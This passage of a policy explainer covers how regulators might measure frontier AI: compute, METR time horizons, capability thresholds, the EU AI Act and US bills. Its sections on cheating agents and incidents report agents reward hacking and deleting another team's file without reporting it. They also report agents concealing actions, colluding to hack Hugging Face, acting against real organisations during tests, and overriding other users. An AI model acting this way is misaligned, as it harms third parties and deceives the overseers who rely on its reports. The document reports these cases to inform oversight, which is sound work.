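| Early | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Developers can measure it only after pretraining, though they can forecast it |
| Comparable | Yes, if developers count the same operations | Only on the same text, with a correction for tokens |
| Hard to game | Fairly, because chips and electricity leave records | No, a developer can raise it at little cost |
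| Tied to capability | Loosely, and algorithms keep changing the relationship | More closely, but it leaves out reinforcement learning |

A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing, because so much recent progress comes from getting more out of the same compute. That is a good argument as long as developers report their loss honestly and have no reason to raise it. They have had no such reason so far, which is partly why the published figures are informative, but a binding limit would give them one. A regulator could avoid this by using loss only to decide when to start testing, so that a high figure would not exempt anyone. Compute is the safer choice for defining a legal class that companies want to stay out of, but the threshold would have to be low enough to include models like the 2026 Claudes and would need regular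 revision.

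## Autonomy: testing what a model can do as an agent

Training compute and pretraining loss describe a model before anyone gives it tools and a task. Regulators also need to know the model's **autonomy**, which is the length and difficulty of the work it can complete without help. A criminal with no expertise gets a good deal more from a model that can work alone for a day than from one that needs an expert to correct it every ten minutes.

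### Autonomy, skill and permission

A model can be highly skilled in a field without having much autonomy. It might answer almost any single question about chemistry but lose track of a week-long project on the second day, when it has to remember why an earlier step failed. Testers have to give a model long tasks to find out whether it has this weakness.

Autonomy also differs from permission, which is what people allow an agent to do. A shop can let a weak model issue refunds while a laboratory keeps a strong one in a sealed environment. Managers can quickly change an agent's permissions without changing its abilities, so a company's use of agents is a poor measure of their autonomy. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers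 evidently trust agents with a lot of work, but the agents could have spent many of those hours failing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's **time horizon**, the length of task that a model has a given chance of completing, usually 50 percent. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a clear result that a computer can check.

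METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so a single slow worker affects the geometric mean less. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.

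It then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on some practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. ADeLe uses the same kind of curve, but METR puts the length of the task in place of its rated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 0.7. The curve gives these chances of success:

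| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89 percent |
| 1 hour | 80 percent |
| 2 hours | 67 percent |
| 4 hours | 50 percent |
| 8 hours | 33 percent |
| 16 hours | 20 percent |

The 80 percent horizon is about one hour, a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. To get the exact figure, set P to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives a task ln 4 / k doublings shorter than h:

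ln 4 / 0.7 ≈ 1.98 doublings

4 hours / 2^1.98 ≈ 1.01 hours

With a flatter curve, the gap is wider. If k is 0.5, the 80 percent horizon falls to 35 minutes. At 99 percent reliability, even the steeper curve gives a horizon of only about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and one broken task could distort the result.

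The 50 percent horizon may suit a regulator worried about attackers, who can check the results and try again, but it would badly mislead a hospital that wants to leave an agent unattended.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, so a model may finish a four-hour task in well under an hour. Adding more of the same work doesn't make a task longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A genuinely long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

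A 50 percent success rate is also an average, and a model's odds can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help only with the last group. This is slightly alarming for a regulator, because an attacker whose task is one the model always completes has a reliable tool, even if the model's average success rate is much lower.

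### The latest values

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. Five of the results are below.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
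| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose 55 percent with no change to the model, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

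METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its log and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That is the latest entry, and developers have released several stronger models since.

A regulator could try to extend the trend instead. On the new tasks, the horizon doubled every 131 days if METR starts the trend in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. A year of growth from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes gives

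5.33 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 37 hours

5.33 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 92 hours

So the leading models might now manage a working week's worth of work, or more than two weeks' worth, and this large difference depends on the choice of starting year.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Part of METR's difficulty is that it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those; the times for the rest are estimates. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses 50 percent lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can move it a long way.

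Making more long tasks is slow and expensive. Timing one task with five people who each spend 40 hours on it takes 200 hours of skilled work. Thirty such tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. Some of the five will fail, and METR's average includes only successful attempts.

Errors in the human times make the fitted curve too flat. If some tasks labeled as eight hours really take two hours and others really take twenty, success seems to depend less on task length than it does. In an analysis of its assumptions, METR (2026) expects this to lower the 80 percent horizon and, for the most capable models, raise the 50 percent horizon. One attempt at a correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

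About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Removing these tasks barely changes the 50 percent horizon for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, although METR thinks that model's high scores on them were legitimate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a laboratory can tune a model even to the private tasks, because their topics are public. It also complains that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025", and doubts that the horizon adds much to the percentage of correct answers.

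METR originally argued, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that the trend is so steep that even large measurement errors hardly affect a forecast. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast is off by only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or roughly two years at the seven-month doubling time METR had found at the time. This is a good defence of forecasting, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide about one model this month, because a factor of ten is the difference between an afternoon's work and a week's.

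The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, because neither the people nor the models attempting them know the background. METR (2025) also had agents work on real software projects and found that automatic scoring overestimated the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but code that passes can still be unacceptable because it lacks documentation or is too hard to maintain.

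### Tests of AI research

Regulators have particular reason to watch AI research, a long and untidy kind of work, because agents that speed it up would also bring forward the next generation of models. Most of the evidence comes from the developers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

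OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This is sensible, but agents may do worst on research whose results are hard to check, so the published success rates could be too high.

A second OpenAI report followed on 18 November. As The Rundown AI relays, agents completed these shares of their tasks without anyone stepping in:

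| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Fitting METR's curve through the two October figures gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about a quarter of an hour. This calculation from two points is crude, but the result is far below what METR found on its own tasks five months before, when an earlier model was already beyond its 16-hour limit. The March figures give a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled roughly every five months, which is fairly close to METR's rate.

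This is because OpenAI's tasks depend on its own code and on things its staff know, and because an agent gets no credit if a researcher has to intervene. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. A regulator who counted those as successes would greatly overestimate the agents' autonomy.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. This measure differs from OpenAI's, so the 26 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent. METR has separately judged that AI assistance probably explains most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress on clearly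 defined tasks.

### One level for uneven abilities

The 46 percent also combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the code that serves finished models to users.

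An average of such figures depends on which tasks people hand over. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would be

0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.68

and with the proportions reversed it would be

0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.25 ≈ 0.36

The mix of tasks in OpenAI's own trend changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate rather than from better agents.

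The average is also a poor guide to a project that needs both skills. If the project consists of one task of each kind and the results are independent, an agent completes it alone with a probability of only

0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20

even though its average success rate on the two tasks is 52 percent.

A regulator would do better to keep these results separate and choose among them for each decision than to assign each model a single autonomy level. A law that set a single level would have to settle which result counts, and that depends on the decision. The weakest necessary skill matters most in judging whether AI could run a research programme without people, because people would have to do whatever the AI couldn't. For misuse, the strongest dangerous skill matters more, since an attacker can do the rest by hand.

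The gaps may also close at different times. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. An autonomy level based on agents' lack of research ideas would already need to be reviewed.

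### Agents that cheat

An agent that works for hours without supervision has many chances to misbehave before anyone checks. Gray Swan, a security company, tests for one kind of misbehavior called **reward hacking**, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

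These are some of the cheating rates published by early December 2026. The first four come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the last from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the top two could easily be chance. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent could not. Small rates also add up when agents do a lot of work. Over 100 tasks, an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time has a chance of cheating at least once of

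1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

At 8 percent, the model is practically certain to cheat at least once. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's, and a model may behave better when a task looks like a test. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they will behave in real work.

A time horizon measures none of this. Two models could both have a horizon of ten hours even if one of them deletes other people's files to complete its tasks. Cheating can also inflate the horizon if a tester mistakes a trick for a solution, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand. The US evaluator CAISI has built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

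METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside tests in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and concealed something or tried to avoid detection. The list is evidence that such behaviour happens in practice, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents did without incident in the same period.

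### Teams of agents

Gray Swan's test covers one agent, but people increasingly run several together. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents can be more effective than individual agents but less aligned (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*).

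In November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues investigated in *Aligning AI Teams* why teams of agents are less safe than single agents. They had agents work on two software projects (a tool for prioritising patients with suspected sepsis and a news recommender) and write ten consulting proposals. Much of the gap in safety came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in human groups when everyone assumes that somebody else will speak up. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe and more likely to ignore a problem or explain it away.

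Making a single agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. Having the agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat didn't reliably help. More capable models didn't show a consistently larger or smaller gap. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another, so a regulator couldn't estimate a team's behaviour by applying a standard correction to a single agent's result.

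The agents in that study shared a goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) each served a different simulated user. The users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group of agents did worse than a single agent serving everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

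These simulations cover a few kinds of task, and the size of the effect in real companies is unknown. Still, it is fairly clear that a developer who sells a model as part of a team needs to test the team, with the coordination rules that customers will use.

### When tests reached real systems

The agents that reached real outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so in different circumstances, but generally each had a difficult technical goal and some route to the outside world, and pursued the goal further than its operators intended.

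At AISI, agents reached real targets through internet access, which testers had granted because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. If these include the nine of 43 runs that Anthropic counted for Claude Mythos 5, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

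Coordination between agents made some of the incidents worse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. Anderson argues that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each of its members has, much as Srinivasan and colleagues found in their simulations. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release.

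AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, made three changes before it resumed. These were tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs the evaluations and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October, about two months after the incident, it could resume most of its testing.

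### What this means for a regulator that tests agents

A regulator that runs such tests itself should expect an agent to go out of bounds sooner or later. Suppose it runs a challenge 50 times under AISI's old conditions. At the overall rate of 10 in 122, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − 10/122)^50 ≈ 0.99

Even at the other models' rate of one in 79, it is about 47 percent. Testers therefore need to contain an agent from the first run. Instructions to stay within the exercise aren't enough, since the agents in question had gone beyond their task.

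Containment makes tests less accurate, because an agent without the internet can't look things up or download tools and may fail at something that an attacker's agent would manage. Testers can copy useful material into the sealed environment, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

AISI has since shown that a demanding test is possible. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose design had passed a security review. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so the test was closer to real hacking than an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models found a way in by themselves.

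Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did. When METR (2026) investigated the OpenAI incident, it had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". A regulator with a smaller staff would depend on such help even more. Monitoring during the run is more valuable than a thorough investigation afterwards, because it can stop the harm.

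Testing agents also poses a legal problem. If an agent broke into a hospital's computer systems during one of the European Commission's own tests, the Commission would have done something it can penalise developers for. It would be wise to decide beforehand who can halt a test, who must warn the victims and who pays for the damage.

Even a well-contained test of a finished model may come too late. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure while it was still training its next models. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A regulator who first gets access to a model shortly before its release cannot test for those risks in time and has to rely on the developer's own controls.

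## Capability thresholds: where the line is drawn and what it triggers

A regulator who has measured a model's hacking skill or time horizon still has to decide what result should lead to action. A **capability threshold** is a level of measured capability at which a legal duty or safeguard begins.

A relative threshold depends on what other models can do. Under the EU's relative threshold, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. An absolute threshold is set at an ability that would enable a particular harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and it doesn't change as other models improve. Company safety frameworks mostly use absolute thresholds.

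### A model that doesn't change for two years

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2025 that is among the best in the world and can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. In 2027 the developer still offers the model unchanged, but a dozen newer ones are much better. Under a relative threshold, the old model drops out of the class and its developer no longer has the heavier duties, while an absolute threshold keeps the model in the class.

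It could drop out quite soon. Take a rule that covers every model within ten points of the leader on Epoch AI's index, where the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A model that leads on the day of its release would leave the class after

10 / 14 ≈ 0.71 years

or about eight and a half months.

There are good reasons to remove a two-year-old model from the regulated class. A regulator with a few dozen testers should probably spend its time on newer models, which are more likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. Two years of use have shown how people misuse the old model. If the danger was hacking, software companies have had time to repair the flaws the old model could find, and an attacker who can use a better model gains little from it. If models never leave the class and ten enter every year, it will also contain 50 after five years, most of them obsolete.

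The case for keeping the model in the class is that it still enables as much harm as before. Instructions for making a pathogen will work as well in 2027 as they did in 2025. Attackers may also prefer a model with weak safeguards to the most capable one, and a developer without legal duties has less reason to maintain its safeguards. Better scaffolds built since the model was tested may even make it more useful to attackers. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call it the "moving target problem" when a model loses its classification although its risks and use haven't changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the "most advanced".

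The argument for keeping the model seems stronger in biology than in hacking, because defenders adapt more slowly in biology. But a relative threshold has the advantage over an absolute one that nobody has to know in advance which abilities are dangerous, so it would cover a leading model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at breaking cryptography. A regulator could reasonably use a relative threshold to choose which new models to examine and an absolute one to decide which safeguards must stay in place.

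### How the AI Act classifies a model

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The article specifies no benchmark or score, and its only number is the 10²⁵ training operations above which regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities.

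The result is a relative definition with a fixed number attached. If the 2025 model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that figure will be the same in 2027, so the presumption will keep the model in the class even after it stops meeting the definition. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. Raising it would end the presumption for old models that have fallen behind, but also for new ones that reached the frontier with little compute.

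*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition on high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well before training, as recital 112 notes, so they can often give notice before the model exists. With the notification, a developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

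The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 offers no such procedure to a developer whose model entered the class through its high-impact capabilities. In 2027, the developer of the unchanged model would therefore have a decent argument under the definition but no obvious opportunity to make it.

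### Reach and the other criteria in Annex XIII

The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results (including those on autonomy), and its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It also considers the number of registered end users. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion.

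There is a good reason to count a model's reach, even though reach isn't a capability. If one model screens job applicants for thousands of companies and has a bias, they will all make the same mistake at once. Hacker and colleagues point out that such an error could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation together. The Digital Services Act already regulates by reach, placing its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An old platform keeps those duties while it has that many users, even if a more advanced one has appeared.

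If a model's importance is measured by its reach, the same model could become more important between 2025 and 2027 without changing, as more companies built products on it. But reach is hard to count when anyone can download a model and run it without registering.

Another obstacle is legal, because under the Act a risk is systemic only if it is "specific" to the high-impact capabilities that some general-purpose models have. A mediocre model with 50,000 business customers easily meets the criterion for reach, but its developer could argue that any harm it does is unrelated to advanced capabilities. The Commission could answer that Article 51 allows designation for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, and the impact provision would mean very little if every designated model had to be near the frontier.

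### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

A similar dispute concerns models that are clearly at the frontier. Article 51 suggests that their capabilities alone put them in the systemic-risk class, because a model qualifies if it meets "any of the following conditions" and one condition is having high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 supports this reading, stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

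Hacker and colleagues disagree. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That risk must be significant, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it. Otherwise, they argue, a model with near-perfect guardrails would count as a systemic risk merely for being very capable.

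Article 52 gives them some support, since it lets a developer argue that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk. But the developer has to prove this, and legislators expected such cases to be exceptional. Together, the two articles most naturally mean that capabilities are enough to bring a model into the class but not always enough to keep it there. The burden of proof matters in practice because, if the Commission had to demonstrate a systemic risk before any duties applied, a developer could contest the evidence for months while people used the model.

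The word "specific" is also hard to interpret. If it referred to whole categories of risk, such as cyberattacks, hardly anything would qualify, because older models can help with cyberattacks too. If it covered capabilities that the most advanced models share with ordinary ones, even generating text would qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broader reading, but they conclude that the law supports a middle one, under which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

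Suppose that only the best models can help a novice make a pathogen, but a year later ordinary models can do it equally well. The danger has grown because more people can get the help, yet under this definition it is no longer systemic because it is no longer specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues want legislators to define systemic risk without reference to the frontier, and to decide separately which developers should have the heavier duties. That choice could depend on compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Legislators could then make that decision openly, on grounds of cost and enforcement, without claiming that only the best models can do great harm.

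### What it costs to put the line in the wrong place

A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The best level depends on what happens to the models above it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose developers release 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and testers give each a score. Catching a harmless model costs €1 million if the consequence is extra testing and €20 million if it is a ban. Missing a dangerous model costs €100 million on average, because it has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 billion in damage. For simplicity, assume that extra testing or a ban always prevents the damage.

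| Threshold | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Total cost with extra testing | Total cost with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 0 | €45 million | €900 million |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | €120 million | €500 million |
| 60 | 7 | 3 | €307 million | €440 million |
| 70 | 1 | 6 | €601 million | €620 million |

The best threshold is 40 for extra testing and 60 for a ban, so a law that uses one threshold for both will get at least one of them wrong. Two thresholds would be better, so that a model scoring 45 gets extra testing and one scoring 65 stays off the market until its developer has dealt with the danger.

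The 1 percent chance of disaster is a guess, and the cheapest thresholds depend on it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, missing a dangerous model costs €10 million on average, and the cheapest thresholds rise to 50 and 70. Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so people who accept the same test results can still disagree about the right threshold.

Test results also vary from run to run. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60, and its measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. With a threshold of 60, a model whose true score is exactly 60 will pass as harmless about half the time. To catch it 95 percent of the time, the regulator has to lower the threshold to

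60 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 53.4

If the regulator averages four independent runs, the standard deviation halves and the threshold can go back up to about 56.7. But repeating the test doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If testers typically get five points less out of a model than a determined attacker would, the threshold has to come down five points, to 51.7. A lower threshold catches more harmless models, which is easier to justify when the consequence is another test.

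When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. But it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### How companies state their thresholds

Companies usually describe their thresholds in words. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "high" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "critical" threshold in hacking if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A model that reaches "high" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development.

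Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025, had a similar threshold for weapons, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. A model would reach the policy's AI research threshold if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Both companies therefore name a kind of person and a task, but OpenAI's biology threshold is based on how much a model adds to what a novice could do anyway, while Anthropic's research threshold is based on whether the model can replace a person.

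Both companies define their thresholds in words rather than as scores. A threshold like "a novice can make a pathogen" doesn't go out of date the way a benchmark does when every model gets 95 percent. But someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful", and that person normally works for the developer. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached "critical" in cybersecurity, outsiders had no published number to check the decision against.

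Even a threshold stated in words can shift if it depends on what tools are already available. An attacker in 2027 may get little extra help from a new model because older models already provide most of it. Each model could then add only a little to the one before, and none would ever cross the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this problem in biology by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

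Several US states rely on companies' own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that under SB 53 California trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar approaches. Developers know the most about their own models, and rules written too early could entrench bad tests. But if a government only checks whether companies keep their commitments, it can do little when those commitments are too weak.

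### The three bills in Congress

In late 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much a developer must do before the government intervenes.

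The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal sponsorship. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the July version, in which coverage depends on compute and money. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework that includes its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier.

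The text of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts spending on security and evaluation towards these amounts, so a company near the limit could reach the stricter tier by testing its models more. A more serious weakness is that the summary describes a power for officials to raise the thresholds but none to lower them. Officials may well need to lower them, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

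A model's abilities matter mainly through the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If the Secretary of Commerce found that such a risk was present or impending, the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing and could renew it only with a new finding.

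These numbers measure harm rather than capability. No test can show directly that a model would contribute to 50 deaths, so a verifier has to infer it from the model's skills, safeguards and likely users. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers it a strength that the bill leaves such judgements to licensed verifiers rather than writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change. However, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

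Another problem with the definition is that it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once anyone can download a model that gives such help, the developer of a later model could argue that the help its model gives no longer counts. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime, with independent organisations doing the testing. Like the ban in the invented example, a refusal would be a serious mistake if the model were harmless. MONITOR would therefore need more accurate tests than a law that only required a safety report.

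The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were asking experts for comments when they released an outline in November. Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

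| Rule or proposal | What brings a model or developer under it | Who decides what level of capability is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The Commission |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified level of hacking ability | Federal agencies |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, in their own frameworks |
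| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers and licensed verifiers, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | A new regulator, with independent testers |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external use of a frontier model | The Commerce Department |

Among the rules already in force, only the executive order decides what it covers by measured capability, and its threshold is secret. The EU and California publish their thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used in training.

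SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This is harder to measure than a level, because it depends on the distance between two scores. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent when METR changed its tasks, although the model was the same. If a rule allowed a company's time horizon to double once every six months, that revision alone would amount to

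log₂ 1.55 ≈ 0.63 doublings

or nearly two thirds of the allowance. CAISI would have to test the old and new models on the same tasks, and those tasks would have to be hard enough for both.

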